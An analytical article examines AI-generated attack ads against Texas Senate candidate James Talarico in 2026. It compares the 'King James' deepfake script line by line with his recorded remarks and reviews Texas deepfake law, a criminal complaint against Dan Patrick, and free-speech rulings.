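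Waltens points to a later vote that fits the Republican account better. In 2025, Talarico voted against Senate Bill 1257, which required health plans that cover transition procedures to also cover side effects, follow-up care and reversal. Ennis's explanation for the 2023 vote, that the ban was too broad, can't apply to this bill, which did not ban anything.

So Paxton had reason to say that Talarico's emphasis had changed, and the setting of the June statement makes the change look like a campaign decision. On trans athletes, at least, Talarico had begun to move before he faced Paxton. Guo (2026), in *In reversal, James Talarico says he opposes trans athletes in girls’ sports*, notes that he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in January that rules would sometimes keep them out. But Republicans often claimed more than a change in emphasis. Paxton's spokeswoman Madison Cercy said that Talarico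 "supported and voted for the mutilation of children". He had voted against a bill to ban certain treatments, and without the ban the decision would have been left to parents and doctors. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that he had called surgeries "life-saving health care", but he had used the phrase for everything the bill would ban.

The June statement covered surgery but not puberty blockers or hormones, which Talarico had voted to keep legal for minors. Both sides tended to make the statement sound broader than it was.

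### Whether the parody misled less

That gap makes the song's line about girls on hormones more accurate than it first appears. The line is crude, but it refers to a treatment banned by the 2023 bill, which Talarico voted against. The line about "all your offspring" has no such basis, because he had never proposed changing any child's gender, and medical care for transgender minors requires a parent's consent. Citizens for Sanity may have finished the ad before the podcast came out on June 8. But it had two weeks to reconsider before PolitiFact's article, and most of the series was still on its X account.

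The surgeon ad features the one treatment that Talarico had publicly opposed two months earlier, and it shows a young child in the bed. Transition surgery on minors is extremely rare, and no medical guidelines support it for young children, according to the PolitiFact fact-check in *Media Monitor*. The ad therefore misrepresents both his position and medical practice.

Common Dreams thought the dress ad was "unlikely to fool most voters" and the March video of Talarico reading his posts was far more capable of fooling them. This is surely correct if fooling voters means making them believe that the scene happened, since hardly anyone would think a Senate nominee had filmed himself dressed as Maria. The surgeon ad is realistic, but it is also unlikely to fool voters in this sense, because most would know that Talarico is a politician and not a doctor. Either ad could still lead viewers to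 believe that he wants children to have these treatments, even if they know the pictures are fake.

Viewers who recognize a parody expect exaggeration and may discount its claim. The surgeon ad has no joke in it, and it presents a frightening situation, a vulnerable child and a calm, lifelike Talarico seriously. For that reason, and because its central claim is further from the record, it is the more misleading of the two ads. If the American Principles Project had shown a cartoon Talarico holding a scalpel, the claim about surgery would have been just as false but probably easier to dismiss.

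The street preacher ad from the Citizens for Sanity series is harder to classify as parody or deception. The woman shielding her children is broad comedy, but Talarico does preach, and he did say that God is nonbinary. A viewer who knew both facts could easily think he had said the lines about Jesus and whiteness in a sermon, even if the ad as a whole looked like a parody.

Some people objected to the dress ad without assuming it would fool anyone. Frank DeVito, a lawyer at the right-wing Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but said it was "not good" to generate a video of an opponent saying or doing something he had not. His objection applies to parody as well as to realistic video. Other opponents of Talarico were delighted and boasted of "programming boomers with AI brainrot ads", which seems inconsistent with the idea that everyone would recognize the ad as satire.

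Sandra Cai, whose company sells deepfake detection, argues that "by the time a viewer questions what they saw, the impression is already made". This is plausible, but she offers no measurements and her business depends on people believing it. The argument would also apply to many ads made without AI. Robertson (2026), in *Republican Ads Distort the Facts in Claiming Democratic Support for 'Sex Changes'*, found flawed claims about children and transition in Republican ads across several congressional races. PolitiFact rated False a Texas PAC ad that said Talarico had supported taxpayer-funded "sex change surgeries on young children". The ad based this claim on his vote against Senate Bill 14.

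In Texas PAC's most extreme ad on the subject, a real woman introduced herself to the camera as Miriam, a mother of five, and said Talarico supported jailing parents who would not have their children surgically transitioned. Legum identified her as Miriam Evans, a Republican activist from the Dallas area. He traced the claim to a 2019 newspaper article about a child custody bill that did not involve surgery or criminal charges. At a hearing on that bill, Talarico had said it was "abusive" to deny a child's gender identity. About two hours after Legum asked Evans and Texas PAC for comment, the ad went inactive on Facebook and Meta's other platforms.

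## Paxton's "King James" ad: a speech Talarico never gave

Ken Paxton's campaign released "King James" just after Labor Day. In the ad, an AI-generated Talarico recites a rewritten Bible and calls himself a Christian who hates Christianity. Paxton appears at the end to say that he approved the message, whereas no candidate had put his name to the dress ad or the surgeon ad.

Conservative commentators defended the ad by saying the words were Talarico's own. His campaign said Paxton had put words in his mouth. The synthetic Talarico speaks only about 65 words, and most of the claims in them have a traceable source, so readers can check how far each side was right.

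### The ad on screen

The title plays on Talarico's first name, James, and the King James Version, the 1611 English translation of the Bible. WND, a right-wing news site, wrote in its headline of the King James Bible becoming the "King James Talarico Bible".

Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) gives the script. The synthetic Talarico opens with the first words of Genesis, "In the beginning," then says God was nonbinary "and he wasn't a Christian". The ad changes God's next words from "Let there be light" to "Let there be six genders", which then come into being.

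The synthetic Talarico next rewrites John 3:16, probably the best-known verse in the New Testament. The verse says that God so loved the world that he gave his only Son, so that whoever believes in the Son will have eternal life. The ad's version follows it as far as the Son, then replaces the promise of eternal life with the claim that Jesus "was a radical feminist and never asked people to worship Him".

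The synthetic Talarico then drops the biblical style and says of himself, "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity." A narrator says, "James Talarico, wrong for Texas." The synthetic Talarico adds, "America is not a Christian nation," and the narrator finishes, "And wrong for America too."

The ad ends with Paxton on screen giving his approval, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*. Federal law requires such a statement in a candidate's television ads but not in videos that appear only online, so the campaign apparently made the ad in a form that stations could air. At an ordinary speaking pace, the script and the approval take about half a minute, the length of a standard television spot.

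It is unclear whether the ad had an AI disclaimer. The Advocate does not mention one, and neither does Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, which calls the ad realistic and discusses the states that require labels on deceptive deepfakes. Paxton's January video of Cornyn and Crockett dancing did have a disclaimer.

### The release and the money

The first reports of the ad appeared on September 8, the day after Labor Day. Giatti (2026), in *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus*, reported that the Ken Paxton for Senate campaign had paid for the ad, which accused Talarico of weaponizing the Christian faith for political purposes.

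According to the San Antonio Current, the campaign timed the release to the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas. National parties ordinarily hold conventions only in presidential election years, so Paxton had an unusual chance to show an ad to a national Republican audience in his own state. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, another Texas Republican, also had a new AI ad that week. He had posted it over the holiday weekend, and it showed fake versions of three Democrats, including Talarico. Asch (2026), in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*, presented Paxton's ad as part of a growing habit among candidates of using AI to depict their opponents.

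Paxton posted the ad on X, and it was also on YouTube. The reports on it name no television station and give no figure for an ad buy. The following week, on September 15, *Paxton campaign makes first major ad buy in Senate race* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported that the campaign was launching its first substantial broadcast buy of the general election, for two other ads, which suggests that any earlier broadcast buy for "King James" was small. The two ads were about the economy, and the campaign planned to run them on broadcast, streaming and digital platforms in the Harlingen, Laredo and Corpus Christi areas of South Texas.

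The campaign was still using the ad at that point. Gore (2026) wrote the same day, in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, that Paxton "is running" it, which could mean paid placement online or simply that the video was still up. The article is from FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

When Paxton first spent seriously on television, his ads were about the economy, and he seems to have left "King James" mostly to supporters, critics and reporters to spread. In June, Citizens for Sanity had gotten a lot of attention for a modest sum by leaking the size of its ad buy. Paxton may have gotten his for less, since reporters will cover a candidate's ad without a leak.

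Outside groups had far more money to spend. MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with President Trump, planned to spend at least $10 million in Texas, half to support Paxton and half to attack Talarico, according to a federal filing reported by Reuters and cited by The Advocate. The reports don't connect that money to the "King James" ad.

### The script against the record

The writers evidently had a remark by the real Talarico in mind for most of the lines. He made these remarks over about three and a half years, in several settings.

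| The ad | Closest recorded words | Date and setting |
|---|---|---|
| "God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary" | October 2021, Texas House floor |
| "he wasn't a Christian" | "God is not a Christian" | October 22, 2023, sermon in Austin |
| "Let there be six genders" | That there are six biological sexes | April 2021, House committee hearing |
| "a radical feminist" | "Jesus was a feminist" | 2022, sermon |
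| "never asked people to worship Him" | "not once in the entire Bible did Jesus ask us to worship him" | October 27, 2024, Facebook video |
| "I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same | March 2021, podcast |
| "America is not a Christian nation" | Uncertain | Uncertain |

In 2021, Talarico based his argument on an interpretation of the opening of Genesis. The ad starts from the same passage and changes only the tense of "God is nonbinary," but its synthetic Talarico replaces the biblical text instead of interpreting it. To a Christian who believes that the Bible is the word of God, a politician who rewrites it is doing something much worse than one who misreads it.

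The ad also leaves out Talarico's later explanation that he had been "deliberately provocative", which Paulsen (2026) reported in May in *Talarico walks back comments on religion and gender after Paxton's win*. He said he had meant that God transcends gender, an idea that The Advocate, citing The Texas Observer, says is consistent with mainline Protestant teaching.

#### "God is not a Christian"

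Talarico said this in "God Is Not Christian: Confronting Christian Nationalism", a sermon of nearly 20 minutes at St. Andrew's Presbyterian, his home church in Austin. Christian nationalism is the belief that the United States is by nature a Christian country and that its laws should reflect that.

Wheeler quotes the surrounding passage in *Talarico Says ‘God Is Not A Christian’ In Unearthed Sermon*, written for the conservative Daily Wire. Talarico spoke of "many pathways to the sacred", quoted the Islamic mystic Rumi, and then said, "God is not a Presbyterian. God is not a Christian." A few sentences later, he said that God is love and that Jesus opposes anything that gets in the way of love between neighbors, including religion.

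The sentence about Presbyterians matters because he was saying it to Presbyterians, in their church, about the denomination he hoped to serve as a pastor. It makes clear that the next sentence means God does not belong to any human group. The ad drops that sentence and sets the idea at the beginning of time. Taken literally, the ad's line is hard to dispute, since there were no Christians at the creation, but viewers will hear it as an insult to Christianity.

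More context would not have satisfied every voter, though. Wheeler's main objection is that the sermon appears to reject the statement in the Gospel of John that Christ is the only way to God. "Many pathways" is hard to reconcile with that verse, which many evangelicals regard as central. Talarico also read out a list of jokes, from his pastor Jim Rigby, about why beer is better than religion. One was that the law forbids forcing beer on minors who can't think for themselves. Paxton could have used the recording of that joke, which would have offended many churchgoers without any AI.

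Wheeler overreaches in saying the sermon showed "deep disdain for Christianity". Talarico did say that he sometimes hesitated to tell people he was a Christian, but he blamed Christian nationalism, which he called a "cancer on our religion". The phrase "our religion" suggests that he was criticizing Christian nationalism as a Christian, not rejecting the faith.

#### "Let there be six genders"

This is the least accurate of the lines that have a source. Like Paxton's nickname "Six-Gender Jimmy", it replaces "sexes" with "genders", although Paxton got the wording right in his victory speech in May.

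The ad also changes the authority for the claim. At the 2021 hearing, Talarico appealed to "modern science". The ad has him credit God with ordering six genders into existence, which turns an argument about biology into a new doctrine of creation. Nothing in the quoted record shows him teaching anything like that.

On September 9, the day after the first reports of the ad, Talarico said on Fox News that he withdrew even his original claim. An ad that quoted him correctly would have been outdated almost immediately, though Paxton could still have used it to show that Talarico had once made the claim.

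#### The radical feminist who never asked for worship

Talarico's 2022 sermon on Jesus and women became popular on TikTok. Blaze Media's *Jesus was not ‘a feminist’* quotes him arguing that Jesus constantly defied first-century gender norms by talking with women, learning from them, healing them and trusting them. His main example was the Syrophoenician woman in the Gospel of Mark, whom he called the only person in the Bible to beat Jesus in a debate. She asks Jesus to heal her daughter, and he at first puts her off by saying that the children's bread should not go to the dogs. She answers that even the dogs eat the children's crumbs, and Jesus heals the girl.

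Allie Beth Stuckey, a BlazeTV host, called this blasphemy. She argued that Jesus is God and therefore all-knowing, so he could not have lost an argument or learned something new. In her reading, he used the conversation to teach the woman and the people around him about faith. This is a real disagreement about what Jesus knew as much as about what he thought of women. The ad includes only the label and leaves out the disagreement.

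The word "radical" is harder to trace. It is not in the sermon lines that Blaze Media quotes. An article carried by Acts Social just before the March primary put "radical feminist" in quotation marks as Talarico's description of Jesus, so he may well have used the phrase somewhere. Citizens for Sanity had its synthetic street preacher use the phrase in June. If "radical" is an addition, it is a fairly minor one, since Talarico did call Jesus a feminist and elsewhere called Jesus's teachings radical.

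The ad's line about worship shortens a two-sentence remark that Talarico made while rebuking Christian nationalists. *Who Do You Say That I Am, James Talarico?*, a critic's essay on the Christian apologetics site CrossExamined, quotes both sentences. After saying that Jesus never asked for worship, Talarico added, "All he asks is that we follow him." Because the ad leaves out that second sentence, he seems to be telling Christians that they don't need to praise Jesus, when he was telling them that praise is not enough.

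The essay's objection still stands after this correction. It argues that if Jesus does not deserve worship, he is not divine, and that the Gospels present him as divine throughout. He calls himself the Son of Man, a title from a vision in the Book of Daniel in which the figure receives everlasting power over all nations. He also forgives sins, which the scribes who heard him believed only God could do. The essay concedes that the words "worship me" may not appear in the Gospels, so Talarico's sentence can be literally right. It also credits him with saying that Jesus is more than a great teacher. Talarico also called Jesus "the Son of God" in the feminism sermon.

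The essay discusses the same remark as the ad and interprets it much more harshly. But it quotes Talarico's words in full and links to the video before arguing with him, so readers can check whether the criticism is fair.

### "A Christian who hates Christianity"

Only this line reproduces Talarico's words exactly, apart from the "Look" at the start. It is also the line that would most plausibly damage him without AI.

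Talarico said it in March 2021 on the *Activist Theology* podcast, hosted by the theologian Roberto Che Henderson-Espinoza and the Reverend Anna Golladay. The audio went largely unnoticed until June 23, 2026, when The Federalist's *James Talarico Described Himself As A ‘Christian Who Hates Christianity’* (2026) presented it as an exclusive. The Republican National Committee's research arm also shared it, The Washington Times (2026) reported that day.

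Emmons gives the exchange at length in *James Talarico says he 'hates Christianity' in interview with 'transqueer' theologian*. Espinoza had asked whether going to seminary would help Talarico, given that a seminary is another "dominant system", and how people can opt out of such systems. Talarico agreed, said he always thought of himself as a Christian who hates Christianity, and immediately explained why he stayed. He said he kept getting drawn back because he found nothing in politics or economics as "truly radical or revolutionary as the teachings of that barefoot rabbi".

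The question shows that by "Christianity" he meant the institution, which he was contrasting with what Jesus taught. The fact-checking site Snopes pointed out this explanation, and The Advocate cited its finding to fault the ad for leaving it out. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did James Talarico say he is “a Christian who hates Christianity”?* (2026) summarizes a fact check from late June that reached much the same result. It rated the quotation true, but noted that people sharing it often left out the discussion of institutions and of his attachment to Jesus.

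Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told The Washington Times in June that a seminarian who had dedicated his life to the teachings of Jesus "obviously doesn't hate Christianity". This is persuasive as a description of Talarico's life but awkward as an answer to the quotation, because Talarico had used the word "hate" in describing himself.

Paxton had also paraphrased the line. In a clip from *The Benny Show*, transcribed in Gigafact's *Ken Paxton*, he quoted Talarico as saying, "I am a Christian, but I hate Christianity", and gave this as an example of "his hatred of Christianity". The ad's wording, "A Christian who hates Christianity", is more accurate. It is obviously a paradox, so a listener may suspect that there is more to come, whereas Paxton's version sounds like a confession.

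The missing context both helps and hurts Talarico. After the line about the barefoot rabbi, he said that Christianity could be powerful in the United States because many of his side's opponents belonged to the same tradition. He added that a moral language was encoded in the country's culture, and that people like him had an obligation to draw on it to shift the culture. He complained that his fellow Democrats were not trying.

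If "King James" was meant to accuse Talarico of weaponizing the faith for political ends, as Giatti reported, this was the best evidence available, but the ad does not use it. The Federalist did use it, but went too far in concluding that he wanted to "commandeer" Christianity to preach Marxism. Talarico did call Jesus a "socialist anarchist" from ancient Palestine, but he also said that people need meaning and purpose that no 12-point plan can supply. A man who saw religion only as a tool would also have had little reason to enter a seminary. Still, voters could reasonably be uneasy when a politician discusses how useful their religion might be against his opponents.

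### "America is not a Christian nation"

It is not clear whether or when Talarico said this sentence. It fits his views, since he has preached against Christian nationalism and argues for the separation of church and state. Pat Gray, the BlazeTV host whose show Blaze Media's article covers, counted it among the things Talarico had really said, but the article gives no date or occasion.

The sentence is also ambiguous, which suits an attack ad. It could mean that the country has no official religion, which the First Amendment guarantees, or it could describe the population, in which case it is wrong or at least odd, because most Americans who have a religion are Christians. A speaker would normally make clear which he meant. The ad puts the synthetic Talarico's line between two halves of the narrator's verdict, where he sounds like he is rejecting the country's religion.

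### His own words, or words in his mouth

The synthetic Talarico speaks about 65 words. Eleven of them, all in the podcast line, are an exact quotation. About 20 more reword things he said, some closely ("he wasn't a Christian") and one inaccurately ("six genders"). Another 26 quote or imitate Genesis and the Gospel of John, and no one has produced a recording of Talarico using them for a similar purpose. The rest are "Look" and the sentence about America.

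Most of the words in the NRSC's March video came from Talarico's own posts, so the NRSC could say with some justification that its fake was reading his words aloud. Paxton's campaign could say the same about only one sentence in its "King James" ad.

The performance is invented. Talarico never recited a Bible of his own making, and he never joined these ideas into one statement of belief. The Advocate called the result a "seamless monologue", and its smoothness makes it misleading. An ad made from real clips would have changed rooms, clothes and sound quality every few seconds, and viewers would have noticed the cuts.

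Gray defended the ad on his show. "And he's said all of those things," he told viewers. "Just not right after each other." That concession is honest but doesn't go far enough, because Talarico had not said that there were six genders or that God made them. Blaze Media's headline likewise presents the ad as Talarico's "own words", although the article describes it as a "fictional monologue".

Gray knew that the video was AI-generated, but he still told his viewers that every claim in it was a real quotation. His mistake may show how such a script misleads an audience: some of the lines are familiar and true, so the others seem likely to be true as well. He may already have believed the line about six genders, since Trump and the Republican National Committee had been repeating that version for months.

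A better defence is that political ads have always paraphrased. A narrator could have said, "Talarico thinks Jesus was a feminist and God isn't a Christian", and few people would have objected much. Even "Talarico believes in six genders" would have been an ordinary campaign distortion. But viewers of a narrated ad can hear that Paxton's side is describing Talarico, and can discount the claim. When the same paraphrase comes in the first person, with Talarico's face and voice, it looks like evidence that he holds those views.

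The mock scripture partly protects the ad from this charge. Most people would take the opening as a joke, since they would guess that no Senate candidate had recorded himself saying "Let there be six genders". But the synthetic Talarico then moves from parody to an exact quotation without any change of voice or setting, so a viewer can't tell that the words are now real. Viewers who dismiss the whole ad as a spoof will miss the true quotation, and those who recognize it may believe the rest of the ad too.

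Gore wrote for FactCheck.org that the AI version of Talarico was "repeating several statements the real Talarico made" about religion and gender identity, and that some of them lacked context. Axios agreed about the context but added that the ad had altered some of Talarico's wording, and The Advocate found the same. Comparing the script with his remarks supports this stronger criticism. The podcast line and the line about worship mainly lack context, but "six genders" would be wrong even with context.

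Ennis immediately told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his "billionaire backers" were using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth" because "they can't rely on facts". The charge about deepfakes is correct, but the claim about facts is weaker. Paxton had facts to use, including a genuine recording of Talarico saying that he hated Christianity. Ennis's statement did not dispute any particular line, perhaps because doing so would have meant confirming the one about Christianity. The campaign did not respond to The Advocate's request for comment.

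Paxton's campaign did not respond to The Advocate either. The magazine had asked why the campaign faked a performance when it could have shown real video and quoted Talarico in context, and the campaign does not appear to have explained the decision since. The podcast audio, the sermons and the Facebook video were all available, and Paxton's first general-election ad in May had used six real clips. The Dallas Observer showed that the May ad also stripped out context, so the campaign hardly needed AI for that. AI let it change Talarico's words and hide where quotes had been spliced together.

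Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute told Axios that distrust of AI is one of the few things left and right share, and that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves" than risking some of the backlash. Her advice is easiest to apply to the podcast line, which the ad could have played from the original recording. Talarico would then have had to explain why he said it, but "King James" let his spokesman talk about deepfakes instead.

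## What the law allowed, and the complaint against Dan Patrick

Texas has had a law against election deepfakes since 2019, but reporters contradicted each other about it in 2026. The San Antonio Current wrote in September that there were no laws regulating AI in political ads. KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026), published three days before the election, described such ads as legal except in the last 30 days before a vote. KWBU's account was closer to the statute, but the Current was right in practice about Ken Paxton's own ads, because the Texas law exempts candidates for federal office.

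### What the statute makes a crime

The legislature created the crime in *S.B. No. 751*, which added two short subsections to section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. A prosecutor has to prove five things:

1. The defendant intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
2. The defendant created the video and also caused someone to publish or distribute it.
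3. The publication or distribution took place within 30 days of an election.
4. The video appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".
5. The video was "created with the intent to deceive".

The crime is a Class A misdemeanor, which in Texas carries up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

Anyone who makes an attack ad intends to injure a candidate, so the first element is easy to prove. The fourth is also fairly easy to prove, even if the words are real. Talarico did write the posts in the National Republican Senatorial Committee's March video, but he never stood in front of a flag and read them aloud.

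Intent to deceive is much harder to prove. The statute does not mention AI, disclaimers or parody, so a disclaimer or a joke matters only as evidence of what the maker intended. Citizens for Sanity could have pointed to the Julie Andrews costume as evidence that it did not mean to fool anyone. The NRSC could have pointed to its AI disclaimer, and a prosecutor could have answered that a forensics expert missed it.

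The crime covers only video. It does not cover a cloned voice in a radio ad or a still picture, such as the one showing Talarico as a woman that Governor Greg Abbott posted in June. The law also does not apply to people who only share a deepfake, or to a television station that airs one, because they did not create it. Another section of the same chapter requires many political ads to name who paid for them, with a civil penalty of up to $4,000, but nothing in the chapter requires an ad to disclose that its pictures are fake.

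### The dates and the federal exemption

The 30-day window for the general election opened on October 4. All the ads described so far came out well before then, as did the football ad that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick posted over Labor Day weekend.

| Ad | Paid for by | First appeared | Days before November 3 | Maker exempt as a federal candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading old posts | NRSC | March 11 | 237 | No |
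| Singing in a dress | Citizens for Sanity | June 9 | 147 | No |
| "Dr. Talarico" | American Principles Project | August 7 | 88 | No |
| Football ad | Dan Patrick's campaign | September 5–7 | 57–59 | No |
| "King James" | Ken Paxton's campaign | By September 8 | 56 | Yes |

It is harder to say whether the deepfake subsection covers an old post that was still up on October 4. The section on naming sponsors forbids people to "continue to use" an ad that breaks its rules. The deepfake subsection has no such wording, which suggests that leaving an old post up is not a crime. Paying to show the same video again in October would probably count as distributing it. There is no sign that the groups in the table did this, although the public record of small online ad buys is incomplete.

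Paxton could have released a new deepfake of Talarico on the morning of the election without committing the state's deepfake crime, because he was running for the United States Senate, a federal office. The crime is in Title 15 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. A general provision in another chapter says that, apart from a filing duty, the title "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". The Texas Ethics Commission's rule, *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders*, likewise exempts federal candidates from the laws the commission enforces.

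The exemption had already mattered in the primary. Jasmine Crockett's February 8 ad, with its apparently AI-generated crowd, came out 23 days before the March 3 vote, inside the 30-day window, but she was also a federal candidate.

*Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) reported that experts think the law is failing to keep pace with the technology. That is a fair criticism of a statute limited to video. But the federal exemption has been in the code since at least 1987 and would have protected Paxton just as well if he had hired an impersonator.

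The exemption covers "a candidate," not outside groups that advertise in a federal race. A defendant could argue that if the title does not apply to federal candidates, a deepfake cannot injure them as "candidates" under it. That argument probably fails, because intent to influence the result of an election is enough by itself.

Federal law would offer a stronger defence. The Federal Election Campaign Act has a broadly worded clause that overrides state law on elections to federal office. Under federal regulations, the clause mainly covers campaign money and the registration of political committees, and states can still punish voting fraud and "similar offenses". Texas could argue that an election deepfake is a kind of fraud. An outside group could cite a 2014 ruling by New Hampshire's supreme court that federal law overrode a state disclosure rule for certain campaign phone polls when the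 state tried to enforce it against a congressional campaign.

No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether Texas's criminal deepfake law applies to outside groups in federal races. Going by the text alone, it does. The groups that released realistic fakes of Talarico in June and August took almost no legal risk under this law, but an outside group that released one in late October would have taken a real risk.

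### Patrick's football ad and Goodwin's complaint

The law came closest to being tested in the race for lieutenant governor, a state office that the federal exemption does not cover.

Patrick's ad put three Democrats at college football games. The synthetic Vikki Goodwin, his opponent, proposes a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge" at a University of Texas game, and complains that the crowd should be chanting "taxes" instead of "Texas". Gina Hinojosa, the nominee for governor, demands permits for the finger-gun sign that Texas Tech fans make. The synthetic Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the 12th Man, the school's name for its fans, has to be so gendered. (The tofu recalls Paxton's false claim that Talarico is a vegan.)

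The first complaints were about the ad's use of college football brands. *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* (Priest, 2026) reported that the three universities limit the use of their brands in political ads and that it was unclear whether Patrick's campaign had asked permission. Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that Democratic colleagues had alerted the University of Texas.

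Goodwin then filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on Saturday, September 19, over two Patrick ads that showed AI-generated versions of her. In a sworn affidavit, she said that the person in the video "appears to be me" but "was not actually me", and accused Patrick of intending to deceive Texans (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*).

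The election was still 45 days away, but Goodwin argued that the law applied because in-person early voting would begin on October 19 and mail ballots would go out soon. September 19 was 30 days before early voting began, so it was the first day her argument could work. The posts were still public that day, which was also the federal deadline for sending ballots to military and overseas voters who had requested them. She probably chose the date on purpose.

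Her reading is reasonable, because a law meant to protect voters in the last weeks of a campaign does little for someone who watches deepfakes throughout September and votes in the second half of October. The statute also says "an election" rather than "election day", which leaves some room to argue that an election starts when people can vote.

It is still probably wrong. Most people would take "within 30 days of an election" to refer to the date of the election, and Texas law requires courts to resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute like this one in the defendant's favor. Texas senators also seem to have read the phrase the way most people would. In 2023 they passed a bill to replace it with a period that began 90 days "before the date of the election" and ended on that date.

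Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, responded by telling The New York Times that the videos were "an obvious parody" meant as entertainment and that no reasonable person could see them otherwise. He added that the campaign had not published or distributed any of them within 30 days of the election.

The second answer was better because it did not depend on viewers recognizing a joke. The first is strong for the happiness tax, but it would be weaker for a viewer who saw a few seconds of a lifelike Goodwin calling for a soda tax, which real politicians have proposed. The description of the football ad does not resolve the question for the other ad in her complaint.

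Patrick's campaign took the posts down on September 20, the day after the complaint, according to Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto. Mirto said this "seems like an admission of guilt", but it could just as easily have been caution. Patrick's lawyers may have been unsure whether an old post could become a crime on October 4, and deleting the ads did the campaign little harm because they had already received two weeks of attention.

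No charge appears to have followed. Travis County may also have been the wrong place to bring one, because under the Election Code a Texas resident accused of a Title 15 crime is tried in the county where they live, and Patrick's political base is in the Houston area. Goodwin's complaint therefore left the meaning of the 30-day rule undecided, but it seems to have gotten the videos removed from Patrick's X account. No one got the Talarico ads taken down.

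### The free-speech case against a ban

If a prosecutor had charged Patrick, his lawyers would surely have argued that the law violates the First Amendment. In a 2012 case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal, the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection just because they are false. Speech about candidates gets the strongest protection. A state that punishes it because of its content must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

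Texas has already lost one such case over the same section. John Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, sent text messages that appeared to come from a conservative campaign. Prosecutors charged him under subsection (b), which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), Judge McClure wrote for the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, that the subsection was unconstitutional. One of the nine judges dissented.

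The ruling did not apply to the deepfake crime in subsection (d), but it weakened that provision. Both subsections require an "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and McClure wrote that these words could cover almost any political speech, since its purpose is to influence elections. He added that parody is probably protected even when it is false. Presiding Judge Keller (2024), in a concurrence to *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, worried about the same kind of case that Patrick's side described. She noted that *Saturday Night Live* impersonates politicians and satirical sites invent quotations for them, and quoted a brief from The Onion arguing that parody has to "plausibly mimic the original" to work.

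Texas would have better arguments for the deepfake subsection than it had against Stafford. McClure accepted that the state has a compelling interest in preventing some kinds of dishonesty in elections. Keller suggested that narrower wording, close to "assert as fact", might have saved the provision used against Stafford, and the deepfake subsection has a similar limit because it requires an intent to deceive. It also applies only to video and only for a month.

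Courts elsewhere have been skeptical of broader laws. California passed one in 2024 that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged it. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required lettering was so large that the label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

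Minnesota, like Texas, makes some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 a federal judge rejected a first attempt to block Minnesota's law, and an appeals court agreed. Both courts based their rulings on the plaintiffs' standing and their delay in suing, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Mendez and McClure both relied on the old idea that the remedy for false speech is true speech. This works reasonably well for an ad released in June, since Talarico had five months to tell voters that he had never sung in a dress. But the victim of a convincing fake released on the last weekend of a campaign has no time to answer, which is the best argument for a short window like the one in Texas. The drawback is that the law doesn't cover ads released earlier. Zelly Martin, a communication professor at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that by the time the Texas ban begins,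 "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".

### Disclosure, and the bills that failed

A disclosure rule would have let all of these ads run with a notice. Courts are usually more tolerant of such rules than of bans. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that ads name their sponsors. Requiring a notice that the pictures are fake goes further, because sponsors must also tell viewers how to regard the content. Satirists can reasonably complain that such a notice ruins the joke.

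In 2025, Texas came close to requiring a disclosure on political ads containing altered images, audio or video of things that had not happened. Dade Phelan, a Republican and former House speaker, proposed the requirement in House Bill 366. During his 2024 primary, opponents had sent out a mailer with his face edited onto a picture of another man hugging Nancy Pelosi. The House passed the bill over objections from conservatives who said it could send people to jail over memes. It died in the Senate, where Patrick presides.

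Other Texas lawmakers tried to widen the ban. In *H.B. No. 401*, González proposed deleting the 30-day limit. Another 2025 bill kept the limit but extended the crime to AI-generated images, audio and text.

Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795*, filed for the 2025 session, would have made deceptive election deepfakes a crime year-round. It would also have created a lesser crime for altered still images, with a defense for anyone who clearly labeled the image and an exception for cartoons and obvious satire. Neither protection would have applied to video, although video makers could still have argued that they did not intend to deceive. The free-speech objection to his bill is stronger than the objection to the existing law because a parodist who made a video could have been prosecuted at any time of year, and labeling the video would not have guaranteed protection.

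The three outside-group ads about Talarico would have fallen within the bill's time window, so any dispute would have been about whether they were intended to deceive. The 2023 Senate bill would have had a more uneven effect. Its 90-day window for this election would have opened on August 5, two days before the American Principles Project posted "Dr. Talarico". Patrick's football ad would also have fallen within that window, which the Senate approved while he was its presiding officer.

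None of the bills that rewrote section 255.004 would have changed the exemption for federal candidates, so Paxton could have released "King James" even under Talarico's own bill.

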